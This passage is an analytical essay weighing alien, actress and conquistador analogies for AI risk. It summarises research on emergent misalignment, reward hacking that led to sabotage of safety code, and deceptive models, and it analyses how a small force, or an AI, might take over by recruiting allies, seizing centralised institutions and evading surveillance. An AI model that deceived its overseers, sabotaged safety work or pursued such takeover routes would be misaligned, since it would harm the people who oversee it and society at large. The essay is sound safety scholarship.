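where *p* is the probability of a disaster, *L* the loss it would cause, *r* the share of the expected loss that preparing now would prevent, and *c* the cost of preparing. The alien story makes *p* and *L* vivid. Hanson's objection is that *r* may be close to zero. It was stronger when he made it, because Russell was then allowing about eighty years and nobody knew what the systems would look like. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes models that already operate computers and carry out research projects. Researchers can try out safeguards on these models, whereas the people in the story have no early aliens to practise on.

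In *Human Compatible*, Russell also puts our chance of controlling a superintelligent entity from outer space at "roughly zero", and thinks similar arguments apply to any method of building AI that guarantees we won't understand how it works. He includes whole-brain emulation, which copies a human brain in software. Such a copy would be as humanlike as an AI could be, so his worry here is opacity. Hanson objected that other people's objectives are also opaque, and that by this standard we should reject humans. One of Hanson's readers replied that the methods we use to keep people in check might fail with emulations. For example, if one of a thousand copies commits a crime, it is unclear which of them to punish.

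In the interview where he compared AI to alien slaves, Russell worried about the rights of AI systems and said that if they could suffer, we might have to give up building them. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, suggested designing them to be happy whenever human preferences are satisfied. Russell disliked this too, comparing it to giving people drugs so that they are content to be servants. The argument depends on whether AI systems have experiences, whatever those experiences are like.

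### Where aliens and AI systems match

The table lists the main similarities and differences and the argument each bears on. It assumes that developers will build superintelligence with roughly their current methods.

| | Visiting aliens | Superintelligence | Bears mainly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known similarities | far more capable than us | far more capable than us | preparation |
| | bodies unlike ours | runs on computer chips | foreign mind |
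| | goals uncertain to us | goals uncertain to us | preparation |
| Known differences | no contact with human culture | learns from human writing | foreign mind |
| | nobody on Earth chose them | developers choose among versions | both |
| | brains out of our reach | developers can read and alter its internal numbers | both |
| | can live without us | needs our chips and power stations, at least at first | preparation |
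| | arrive all at once | follows a series of weaker systems that people already use | preparation |
| Not yet known | whether their motives resemble ours | whether its motives resemble ours | foreign mind |

The similarities between AI and aliens give little support to the claim that AI would be a foreign mind. A different physical basis need not produce different thinking, since an abacus and an electronic calculator give the same sums. Our uncertainty about the goals of both does not show that those goals are alike or strange, just as not knowing what is in two sealed boxes is no reason to think that their contents are alike or odd. That uncertainty is enough, however, to support the argument for preparation.

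The last two known differences give people time and bargaining power that the aliens' hosts would lack, though bargaining power could shift toward AI systems as people come to depend on them in turn. A series of weaker systems is useful practice only if what we learn from them still holds for the stronger ones.

The comparison also suggests a creature with its own goals, since aliens who cross space to reach us would obviously have them. A 2023 post on Windows on Theory about metaphors for AI argues that intelligence and the pursuit of goals evolved together in humans but need not occur together in machines. Its author has no doubt that some AI will eventually be like an individual creature, but doubts that most strong AI systems will be. He also expects a long period in which people and AI systems are each better at different things, though the areas in which people are better have shrunk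 a good deal since he wrote.

### Barnett's picture and the unseen actress

The claim that AI would be a foreign mind is based mostly on how training works. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow AI systems instead of crafting them, and the description of Soares's 2025 Clearer Thinking interview, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, refers to the "alien drives" that emerge. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) summarises the argument that training keeps whatever internal machinery happens to earn a high reward, which produces a tangle of strange drives. On this account, the drives lead to the right behaviour in training but could lead to catastrophe in a more powerful system or in unfamiliar situations.

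Barnett drew the opposite picture in his January 2024 essay. He expected AI systems to be "born directly into our society" and to fill "largely human-shaped holes" in it. They would probably share many of our concepts because they learned from our data, and they would work alongside people and befriend hundreds of millions of them. Developers would evaluate and select among them, and customers would prefer the ones they could trust. Progress would come in small steps, and governments would supervise AI much more closely as its effects grew. Barnett called this a deliberately evocative picture, not an argument, and acknowledged that plenty could still go wrong in it.

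The picture has predicted behaviour well. But the training data, testing and customers that Barnett relies on all select for what a system does, and one of the comparisons on his own list gives a reason to doubt that this is enough. Yudkowsky wrote that the character an AI plays is not the AI, which is like "an unseen actress who, for now, is playing this character". Someone who plays a nurse on stage speaks as a nurse would, but need not care about the patients. If she acts well, her performance tells us little about what she wants.

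Comparing a language model to an actress is also an analogy. An actress can have hidden motives because she is a person before and after she plays the part. Before a language model learns to be a helpful assistant, it learns to continue text by all sorts of people, so some observers think there is nobody behind the role. On this view, which Scott Alexander popularised, the model is a simulator that can produce many characters and has no personality of its own. The danger would then be that it slips into a bad character, as Sydney seemed to do, and not that it hides a plan.

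The actress comparison fits better if later training gives a system stable goals that the character does not share, as reinforcement learning on long tasks might. Yudkowsky's comparison shows that humanlike behaviour is possible without humanlike motives. Experiments are needed to find out how often training produces that combination.

### Experiments on present models

Du, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, compared how models and people judge everyday objects. They gave two models, one of which could also process images, sets of three objects and asked which was the odd one out. From 4.7 million answers about 1,854 objects, they worked out the 66 features that best explained the models' choices. Most were easy to name, such as being an animal or a kind of food, and they matched patterns of activity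 in several regions of the human brain. But the models relied more on categories than people did, and less on how things look. The study covers only everyday objects, where text written by humans should help most, and it doesn't address motives.

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani et al., 2025) made a finer comparison, using 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments, and its results were less favourable. The models grouped the items much as people do, but were poor at reproducing people's sense that some members of a category are more typical than others, as a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. This may reflect the text the models learned from as much as a difference between minds, since people rarely need to write that a robin is a typical bird.

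A model can reach an ordinary answer by a strange method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) traces the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out that the last digit must be 5, and the model combined them to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done this, it described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. This fits the actress comparison, because the model gave a human account of a process that was not human. However, people also often misreport how they reached a decision, and the researchers could get a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

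The best evidence about motives comes from studies of how training in one area spreads to others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and does not tell the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did. Few people would have predicted this. But the effect disappeared when the researchers kept the code the same and changed the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a computer security class.

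*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) investigates the cause. The internal feature that best accounted for the bad behaviour responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters in the training text. The model seems to have moved towards being the sort of character who would sabotage a user's code. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the change.

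Anthropic found something similar using training closer to its ordinary practice. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where the cheats worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also tried to sabotage the code of a safety research project in 12% of trials. Ordinary safety training on chat-style questions made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved in longer tasks. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated but mostly did not misbehave in other ways.

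These results were unexpected, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares, but they make sense in human terms. The same code or the same cheating led to different behaviour depending on what it would imply about a person who did it. This is easier to explain if the models have learned human characters in some depth than if they are alien minds with a thin human surface. It offers little reassurance, because human characters include dubious ones. The researchers also set up these situations deliberately, and the models had got most of their knowledge from human writing. Systems that learn more from reward and less from text may generalise differently.

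Reece (2026), in *Alignment and distrust*, quotes Pachocki's view that the fundamental challenge is generalisation, because smarter machines will work in environments ever less like those they trained in, and their values may not carry over. Developers can partly guard against this by testing models and rejecting bad ones, which no one could do with an alien. In October 2026, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was deceptive. But training by an experienced company had still produced a deceptive model, and developers can reject a model only for problems their tests detect.

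Even if AI systems have foreign motives, they are not necessarily dangerous. Carlsmith argues that alien drives would be disastrous in a system that forcefully pursues its own long-term goals, but that developers need not build such a system. They need one that follows instructions and rejects opportunities to go rogue, and it could do so for odd reasons. Image classifiers make mistakes no person would make and are still reliable enough for many uses. He admits that strange motives are harder for people to predict in new situations, and he calls relying on them in systems smarter than we are "extremely dangerous".

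The studies therefore move some features out of the neutral analogy. Present models share many human concepts, unlike aliens as most people imagine them, but resemble those aliens in that at least some of their internal methods are unlike ours. Whether a superintelligence would have humanlike motives is still part of the neutral analogy.

### A source that nobody has observed

The alien comparison is weaker than those with chess, ants and conquest in one respect, because nobody has ever observed an alien. Bartha's test requires a prior association, and we have no cases in which coming from another planet went together with having a strange mind. Franklin at least had a correlation to work with when he compared lightning with the electrical fluid.

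People base their conclusions about aliens on facts about something else. In 2010 Hawking said that a visit by aliens would probably turn out as Columbus's landing did for the Native Americans. Livio (2015), in *Intelligent Machines*, sets this warning beside Hawking's warning about AI and quotes his reason, "we only have to look at ourselves". Some scientists objected at the time to predicting alien behaviour from human behaviour, while others thought human behaviour a reasonable guide. Centauri Dreams' *The Enigma of Contact* (2010) pointed out that we know what happened when human cultures met superior technology, but have "no template" for meeting entirely different beings. An argument that goes from Columbus to aliens and then to AI gains nothing from the middle step, and might as well go straight to AI from the history of conquest, which historians can check.

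Because no one has observed an alien, listeners can also imagine aliens however they like. A 2002 Roper poll found that most Americans were comfortable with, and even excited about, the idea of discovering an extraterrestrial culture, so comparing AI with aliens may reassure as many people as it alarms. Windows on Theory jokes that the Shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, is a perfect metaphor for AI because no one knows what a Shoggoth is, so everyone can agree that AI is one.

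Animals could provide evidence about foreign minds instead. Wiblin once compared predicting AI to predicting octopuses from the sea snails that came before them. Octopuses have evolved separately from us for more than 500 million years, and about two-thirds of their neurons are in their arms, so we can examine how a long separate history relates to a very different nervous system. Yet octopuses also learn mazes, open jars and seem to play, so a separate history does not make everything about a mind foreign. The analogy also has a critical weakness, because octopuses, unlike current language models, did not learn from human writing.

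### What the thought experiment can still show

Because no one has observed aliens, the alien comparison is better understood as a thought experiment. Thought experiments can prove something without new observations. Galileo supposed that heavy stones fall faster than light ones, then imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one. The light stone should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair is also heavier, so it should fall faster. This shows that the assumption contradicts itself, but not how fast stones fall, which Galileo had to measure.

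A thought experiment can show that a foreign mind is conceivable, but not that AI would have one. It can also correct a misleading picture. In a 2023 article for Time, Yudkowsky asked readers to picture a hostile AI not as a bookish thinker sending nasty emails but as "an entire alien civilization, thinking at millions of times human speeds". The image illustrates what it would mean for AI to be that numerous and fast, but it gives no reason to believe that AI would be either, or that it would be hostile.

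The preparation argument fares better, because its real source is our own judgement, which we can observe. People who would prepare for aliens but not for AI can defend their position by naming a relevant difference, and we can test each proposed difference by adding it to the aliens' message. Suppose the aliens write that they have read all our books. We would be relieved that we could talk to them, but would still want to know what they planned. If they said we could examine each visitor and send some home, we would train examiners. If they needed our power stations for the first few years, we would make sure we kept control of the stations. These additions match the main differences in the table. They change how we would prepare, but we would still have reason to.

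People can decide whether and when to build a superintelligence, but they couldn't cancel an alien visit. Some readers may find this difference reassuring, while others will point out that no single company or country can decide for all the rest. Either way, the analogy leads people to think about how to receive a newcomer whose arrival date is fixed, and leaves out the option of delaying it.

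## The conquest analogy and whether a small group can take over

Nobody has seen an alien visit, but the Spanish conquest of Mexico left letters, chronicles and ruins, so people can argue about its causes from evidence. Kokotajlo used it to answer a common argument against AI takeover, that a new AI system would start in a laboratory with little money and no army, so it could win only by becoming stronger than the rest of the world combined. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he calls this picture of conflict simplistic. In a version he nicknamed the China argument, people reason that China is far more capable than any one person and still can't take over the world, so an AI would need a much wider margin than that.

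### The three campaigns

Cortés landed in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He had no legal authority, because the governor of Cuba had changed his mind about sending him. He fought some of the peoples he met and recruited others. In November he entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, an island city of more than 200,000, as a guest, and he soon held the emperor Moctezuma hostage. In 1520 the governor sent a force about twice the size of his to arrest him. Cortés defeated it and took the survivors into his own army. Meanwhile his garrison in the capital massacred Aztec nobles at a religious festival, and the city rose against the Spaniards. They fought their way out with heavy losses on the night Spaniards call the Noche Triste (Sad Night) and took refuge in Tlaxcala, a state hostile to the Aztecs. In 1521 they returned with a huge allied army and took the city after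 a siege of about three months.

Pizarro reached Inca territory with 168 soldiers just as a civil war between two brothers was ending. He arranged a meeting with the winner, Atahualpa, ambushed his retinue and captured him. For months he gave orders through his captive, then killed him and ruled through puppet emperors. One of them, Manco Inca, escaped and led a revolt that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but failed to retake the capital, Cuzco. The last Inca resistance ended in 1572.

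In 1506, Afonso helped the Portuguese king plan to seize ports around the Indian Ocean. Several of his opponents had more cannons than he did. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511. Kokotajlo dates the completion of the plan to 1513, but that year Afonso failed to capture Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, and he did not secure Hormuz, at the entrance to the Persian Gulf, until 1515.

Kokotajlo concludes from these cases that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly, even if it starts with a tiny share of the world's resources, knows little about the territory and quarrels internally. Most importantly, he thinks its lead in technology and in strategic and diplomatic skill can be modest. An AI might therefore need no new physical technology, only better software for drones, cyberwarfare, intelligence analysis and propaganda. The conflict could also be between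 two groups of humans, one with AI advisers, rather than between humans and robots. By the end, the advisers might be the real rulers, using the people who obey them to put down those who don't.

### What made the campaigns succeed

Hesse's causal condition requires that the features an AI would share with the conquistadors helped cause their success. Kokotajlo names technology and skill as those features. The table lists them with the other candidate causes.

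| | Cortés | Pizarro | Afonso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | steel, horses, cannons | steel, horses, guns | better ships and armour, but enemies with gunpowder |
| Experience | Spanish campaigns in the Caribbean | those campaigns and Cortés's example | about a century of Portuguese voyages and forts in Africa |
| Epidemic disease | smallpox from 1520 | an epidemic before he arrived | none of importance |
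| Local allies | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors by 1521 | factions left over from the civil war | rulers and captains opposed to his enemies |
| Support from home | none at first, then men who arrived and joined him | a royal licence and later reinforcements | royal fleets and regular reinforcements |

People disagree about how large the technological lead was. National Geographic's *Guns, germs, and horses brought Cortés victory over the mighty Aztec empire* (2016) credits Spanish weapons with the victory and suggests that one Spaniard could kill dozens or even hundreds of opponents. Kokotajlo thinks the lead was not overwhelming, since armoured men could still die and gunpowder was scarce. One reader of his post replied by quoting the military historian Bret Devereaux, who puts armies in the Americas thousands of years behind those of Europe and Asia in military technology. Devereaux thinks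 the advantages that mattered were mostly old ones, such as steel, horses and disciplined formations, many of which a Roman legion would also have had. He also thinks Portuguese warships were practically unbeatable by any others in the Indian Ocean.

Better weapons did not make the Spaniards safe. According to HistoryNet, a small party of Tlaxcalans surprised them by fighting back, killing two horses and wounding two men. Cortés had expected an easier time because he had already beaten a Maya army, but he didn't realise that it was mostly conscripted commoners. Still, if Devereaux is right, the small force in each campaign had a large lead in something that decided battles, so the claim that a modest lead is enough loses most of its support. A superintelligence would by definition have a great lead in ability, though it would still have to turn that into a lead in weapons or something else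 decisive. The modest-lead claim matters more for weaker systems, which Kokotajlo also had in mind, since he suggested that one AI might take over if it were somewhat better than the others.

Kokotajlo's case for skill relies on a thought experiment. Suppose Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left. Kokotajlo doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, so he infers that the Spaniards had something besides equipment. But their advantage may have been that they were outsiders. Five hundred Tlaxcalans with steel swords would have made Tlaxcala stronger, which its neighbours had good reason to fear, whereas strangers with no past in the region could more easily become everyone's ally.

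Historians have also grown wary of the idea that Cortés simply outwitted people. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall argues that Cortés's famous moves, such as finding an interpreter, recruiting native allies and seizing the local ruler, were routine among Spaniards in the Americas. This fits Kokotajlo's suggestion that the conquistadors' edge was experience rather than talent. Matt Gardiner is more sceptical. In *The Aztec Empire*, an article in an undergraduate history journal, he complains that many earlier accounts rely too heavily on Spanish sources and contrast Aztec irrationality with Cortés's "supposedly superior strategic wiles". Much of what we know about those wiles comes from letters Cortés wrote to the king to justify an illegal expedition.

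Cortés also got much of his knowledge of the country from one local woman. *The Conquest of the Americas (Fifteenth and Sixteenth Centuries)* describes how La Malinche, whom the Tabascans gave to the Spaniards as a slave, translated the Aztecs' language into Maya for a shipwrecked Spaniard, who translated that into Spanish. She told Cortés that the Aztecs were newcomers to the region and warned him of an attack planned at Cholula. So although Cortés himself knew little about the country, he succeeded partly because he found someone who knew a lot about it.

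The evidence is clearest for the role of local allies. World History Encyclopedia attributes their willingness to join Cortés to the burden of Aztec demands for tribute and sacrificial victims. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors at the final assault, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. Spaniards made up about 1% of their own side. Depending on the estimates, the defenders had nearly four times as many fighters as the attackers or fewer than half as many. These figures don't fit a description of the final battle as 500 men against millions. Restall also stresses that Spaniards usually fought as a minority among their native allies.

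### The disease objection

Barnett, who later criticised arguments from analogy in general, made the best-known objection to the 2020 post. He thought Kokotajlo had missed the main cause, which was disease. By some estimates, diseases from Europe and Africa eventually killed 90–95% of the native population of the Americas. An epidemic, probably smallpox, killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and their deaths led to the civil war. Barnett added that Africans had immunity to the same diseases, and that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, when quinine protected them from malaria. If disease was the main cause, he argued, the lesson for AI concerns engineered pandemics, not modest leads in skill.

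Kokotajlo gave two replies. The first was that disease did not help Afonso, so a small force can succeed without it. The second was that if an epidemic kills nine-tenths of a society 10,000 times the size of the invading force, the force still conquers a society 1,000 times its size, which is nearly as remarkable, and it needs only a period of chaos, which civil wars produce often enough without an epidemic.

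Afonso's case is weaker support than it looks, because his was the only campaign without an epidemic and also the only one that brought down no empire. He took ports, though one of them, Malacca, was a state in its own right with far more people than he had soldiers. The arithmetic assumes that a society's strength falls in proportion to its population. Barnett replied that a society that loses 90% of its people has hardly any chain of command left, so its strength falls by much more than 90%.

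The timing of the epidemic supports Kokotajlo's argument. Smallpox reached the Aztecs in 1520, after Cortés had already taken their emperor hostage and won over the Tlaxcalans, and it killed his allies as well as his enemies. Kokotajlo also thought the early death toll was closer to 50% than 90%. He compared this with the Black Death, which killed a similar share of Europeans, and predicted, without having checked, that no small group of outsiders had taken over a large region afterward. However, National Geographic reports that smallpox kept the Aztecs from destroying Cortés's army when it was weakest, after the Noche Triste. Smallpox also killed Moctezuma's successor, Cuitlahuac.

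Kokotajlo at first added a caveat limiting his post's conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew it after reading three history books. One of them, by William Prescott, dates from the 1840s, more than a century before historians gave disease much weight, so the original claim probably still needs the caveat. Disease does not seem to have won Cortés his allies, but it may have saved his army and later helped the Spaniards dominate those allies, as Kokotajlo suggested.

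The objection is no reason to worry less about AI, because an AI would be immune to any human disease. *Book review of 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'* (Johnson, 2026) retells the fictional takeover in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in which an AI called Sable releases a virus that causes cancer, and people then depend on Sable for treatment. The conquistadors brought smallpox by accident and did not understand it. An AI would have to make a disease on purpose without being discovered, which is harder, but it could choose when to release it.

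### Who ended up in control

In these campaigns, a 1% minority came to rule its own allies. Kokotajlo treats the campaigns as cases of small private groups conquering states, more or less without support from home. He allows that Cortés and Pizarro may have won a hearing by claiming to represent a great king. But the kings mattered even more afterwards, when large kingdoms kept the territory that small forces had won. Cortés became governor in 1522, marched to Honduras to punish a rebellious lieutenant, and returned in 1526 to find others running Mexico. He asked Charles V to make him viceroy, but the king gave him titles and land and appointed someone else. Rival Spaniards murdered Pizarro in 1541, and the Portuguese king replaced Afonso in 1515.

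Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, finds the same pattern among the scientists of the Second World War. Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped win the war, but Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman had the power, because only governments could enrich uranium or intercept enough messages to make the scientists' ideas useful. An AI system acting for itself would have no kingdom behind it, so it would have to become the equivalent of one by copying itself or by keeping control of the people who helped it. The conquests give no example of a small force doing this for long.

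The conquests show how a coalition can lose to one of its own members. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) models people who oppose being replaced by AI and can choose whether to help each other. They are easier to defeat one group at a time if they are short-sighted, underestimate the harm a takeover would do to them, think it inevitable, or don't realise how vulnerable society is. The Tlaxcalans probably underestimated the harm. They expected to be rid of an enemy, and although they kept some privileges under Spanish rule, they lost their independence. People who accepted an AI system's help against a rival could make the same mistake.

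### One success and many failures

The Spanish conquest of Mexico is enough to show that a small group can take over a much larger society, even if similar attempts failed elsewhere. A few hundred outsiders set out against an empire of millions, and two years later its capital had fallen and they were leading the winning side. But this is a reply only to sceptics who think that a small group would lack the numbers and wealth to take over, not to those who think that an AI would fail to find allies or that its developers would switch it off.

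Kokotajlo concludes that takeover is less implausible than people think. This is a claim about likelihood, so failed attempts at conquest matter. He denies that the conquistadors had "many failed attempts and a few successes". The table lists some defeats of Spanish and Portuguese forces in the same period, with approximate numbers.

| Expedition | Force | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hernández de Córdoba, Yucatán, 1517 | 110 | The Maya killed about half, and he died of his wounds |
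| Magellan, Philippines, 1521 | 50 ashore | Local warriors killed him and drove off the rest |
| Ponce de León, Florida, 1521 | 200 | He died of a wound, and the colonists left |
| Portuguese ships at Tunmen, China, 1521 | a few ships | A Chinese fleet drove them away |
| Narváez, Florida, 1528 | 300 | Four survived |
| De Soto, south-eastern North America, 1539–43 | 600 | About half survived and founded no colony |
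| Valdivia, Chile, 1553 | 50, plus native auxiliaries | The Mapuche killed him and all the Spaniards with him |

Successful conquerors also suffered defeats. Pedro de Alvarado, Cortés's lieutenant and the conqueror of Guatemala, died in 1541 after a horse fell on him during the retreat from a failed assault in western Mexico. Afonso de Albuquerque lost Goa a few months after first taking it and had to recapture it.

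The failures also help show what caused the successes. De Soto had fought under Pizarro in Peru and had steel, horses and the best available experience, but he conquered nothing. Florida and the lands beyond it had no emperor to capture and no tribute system to take over. Neither did the Maya, whom TheCollector's *Guns vs. Slingshots?* describes as loosely organised city-states and small communities that fought the Spaniards on and off for nearly two hundred years. Centralised empires with resentful subjects fell fastest. The modern world is more like the Maya, since nobody can capture one ruler and command every country, but some states and companies are as centralised as the Inca empire.

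Estimating a base rate from these events would require a list of expeditions chosen before looking at how they ended, for example all those of under 1,000 men that tried to seize territory from a much larger population between 1492 and 1600. That rule would exclude the failed attack on Algiers that Cortés joined in 1541, because Charles V led a large army there. It might also exclude Magellan, who had intervened in a local quarrel. The list would need a definition of success, such as holding the territory ten years later, and would have to include expeditions so disastrous that they left few records. The result also depends on what is counted. The failures above outnumber Kokotajlo's three successes if each expedition counts once. If each target counts once, he can point out that the two largest empires in the Americas both fell, but a count of large empires anywhere would also include China,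 which did not fall.

Kokotajlo has an answer to the charge of choosing cases that fit his argument. He says that after considering Cortés and Pizarro, he predicted a similar story elsewhere at around the same time, and then found Afonso, whom he had never heard of. A correct prediction is some evidence of a pattern. But a search for successes doesn't show how many attempts failed, and the campaigns were not independent, since Pizarro had Cortés's example to follow.

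A low base rate would not be very reassuring if there were many attempts. If ten independent attempts each had a one in ten chance of success, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Spain could keep trying after a failure. The Maya beat Hernández de Córdoba in 1517, another expedition brought back news of Mexican gold in 1518, and Cortés followed in 1519. AI systems might not be able to keep trying, because a failed attempt could expose them, as advocates of AI control point out.

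### Where an AI system would differ

Several differences between a conquistador and an AI system affect the causes of success, and they work in both directions.

| Difference | Effect on the AI's chances |
|---|---|
| It can copy itself and may work much faster than people | Raises them. Cortés could grow his force only by recruiting |
| It has read much of what its opponents have written | Raises them. Cortés learned local politics on the march |
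| It may already work inside its opponents' companies and armies | Raises them. Cortés had to talk his way into the palace |
| It has no body | Lowers them, unless it can use robots or persuade people |
| It runs on its opponents' chips and electricity and has no home country | Lowers them. Spain and Portugal could send more men |
| Its opponents built it, can test it and may be watching it | Lowers them |
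| Its opponents can use other AI systems | Lowers them, unless those systems take its side |
| Its motives may be unlike human ones | Unclear |

The Aztecs and Incas faced people with familiar desires for gold, land and rank, but that familiarity protected them less than one might expect. Kokotajlo notes that the Incas misjudged whether Pizarro would dare to seize their emperor, and then thought the emperor would be safe if they cooperated. If an AI had strange motives, people might be more cautious with it than the Incas were with Pizarro, but they might also find its next move harder to predict.

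Surveillance may be the most important difference. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) suggests that cheap language models could continuously review a more capable system's memories, outputs and emails for signs of malice. Moctezuma had reports of the strangers on his coast in 1518, but he could not read their letters. Kokotajlo gives Japan as an example where good information may have helped. The Dutch had warned the Japanese government before an American squadron arrived in 1853 to force the country to open its ports, and Japan's leader stayed well away from the visitors. Japan had to accept unequal treaties but was not conquered, though domestic opponents overthrew its government in 1868. Kokotajlo cautions that Japanese unity or less American greed may have mattered more.

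The Spaniards fought each other throughout the conquests, so he asks why no local ruler allied with one Spanish faction against another and won. He thinks the Spaniards were united in the ways that mattered, and he expects AI systems to coordinate well even while competing. Understanding AI instead expects that people will be able to copy a leading model, give the copy different goals and ask it for advice. Kraus allows that such systems might collude and exclude us, but doubts that alignment would have to be perfect to prevent it. Developers can test for collusion now by giving several AI agents conflicting instructions and seeing whether they combine against the people in charge.

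### Recent uses of the comparison

Yudkowsky and Soares use the conquest of Mexico in their 2025 book to make a different point from Kokotajlo's. Johnson reports their example of an Aztec warrior who could not have understood a gun, "a stick where they point it at you and you die". The analogy is about our inability to foresee the weapon, not the size of the attacking force. The example shows that someone can lose to a device they could not have imagined. But surprise wears off, and the Aztecs had seen guns for months when they drove the Spaniards out of their capital. Manco Inca's forces destroyed whole columns of Spaniards a few years after first meeting them.

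The book also compares a war with a superintelligence to "a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing down the firepower of a modern military", in a passage that Kraus quotes. Spencer Greenberg, host of the podcast Clearer Thinking, similarly told Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that a group with swords will always lose to a group with guns. "Always" is too strong, as the Noche Triste shows. Both comparisons also begin after the stronger side has its weapons, whereas Kokotajlo's begins with a few hundred men on a beach. A modern army relies on two centuries of industrial development, and sceptics doubt that an AI could acquire the equivalent unnoticed. Understanding AI argues that progress often depends on slow experiments in the real world, however clever the experimenter.

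Reviewers of the book mostly objected to how much it relies on stories. Johnson quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who called the parables and analogies "a distraction, and a poor substitute for arguments", and adds that one can twist a story to prove different points. In a Washington Post review excerpted in Book Marks' *5 reviews you need to read this week* (2025), Grace Byron includes the Aztec warriors among parables that "sometimes read like gibberish". Collier, in *More Was Possible*, finds the book "full of examples that don't quite make sense". Kraus more specifically addresses the book's comparisons of alignment with space probes, nuclear reactors and cybersecurity. He finds historical analogies informative but warns that they can suggest mistaken parallels for a technology with no clear precedent.

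*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses a different precedent for a sudden takeover, the coup of 11 September 1973 in which the Chilean military overthrew President Salvador Allende and ended 46 years of democratic rule. The paper notes that humans carried out the coup, but suggests that an AI could organise something similar remotely. Chile's generals already commanded the country's soldiers, so they were not a small outside force. This makes the coup a poor precedent for an AI that escapes from a laboratory with nothing, and a better one for an AI that governments have come to rely on.

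Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, quotes Cotra's account of how governments could come to rely on AI and lose power to it. In this account, AI agents come to run an AI company and the development of their successors. Governments and militaries depend on these systems, which can then seize power. Steckler takes recent incidents seriously, including agents that escaped from test environments and hacked companies, but doubts that they are early steps towards a military overthrow of governments. He thinks people worried about AI should focus on poorly controlled AI in the armed forces, which is already dangerous and easier to explain to officials.

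Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, criticises Kokotajlo's later scenario, *AI 2027*, in which a superintelligence kills humanity in 2030 to make room for factories and solar panels. Kaveh argues that moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and that nobody could prepare a coordinated global attack without detection. Cortés and Pizarro seized empires that already had roads, stores and officials, and had the inhabitants go on running them. An AI that took over working institutions in the same way could postpone the slow construction until after it had won, but it would still have to avoid detection while it gained control of them.

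## How to decide between rival analogies

The conquest of Mexico and the Chilean coup are both precedents for a seizure of power, but the first is a reason to watch for an outsider with few resources, and the second is a reason to watch a system that governments already trust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a clearly superior rival can defeat even the modest claim that an analogy makes an idea worth taking seriously. People therefore need a way to tell which analogy is better that doesn't depend on which one feels more apt.

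### Whether the rivals answer the same question

Many analogies that seem to be rivals are compatible because they make different points. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has compared AI to nuclear weapons to make the point that everybody loses if AI systems take over, as everybody would lose a nuclear war. Carlsmith has compared it to an engineered virus to make the point that something that escapes becomes harder to contain the longer it is loose. An AI system could have both features, or only one.

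It helps to ask whether both conclusions could be true. If they could, there is no need to choose between the analogies. The ant and alien comparisons are compatible, because a superior being might ignore us for reasons we understand, or take a close interest in us for reasons we never grasp. The chess and conquest analogies are closer to being rivals, since both are about whether a side with few resources can win. They differ mainly over how large a lead that side needs. Miles's amateur faces a far more skilled player, whereas Kokotajlo thinks a modest lead was enough for Cortés.

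### The factor that separates them

Courts often choose between rival precedents by looking for the factor that made the difference. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer of ginger beer liable to a consumer who fell ill from a dead snail in the bottle. The maker could foresee that carelessness would cause harm, and the consumer had no chance to examine the contents. In the same year a court refused to apply this principle to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. In 1941 a court considered a lift that had collapsed after a careless repair. Although a lift looks more like a crane than a bottle of ginger beer, a passenger can't inspect the machinery, so the court followed the ginger beer case and held the repair firm liable.

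The same method works on analogies about AI. One lists the factors that produce the projected feature in each source, crosses out those the sources share, and asks what value the target has for each remaining factor. Bartha meant his account of critical factors to reflect the conversation between an advocate and a critic of an analogy, and two people with rival analogies can have that conversation too. They will usually conclude that the target's value is already known, can be found out, or cannot be learned yet.

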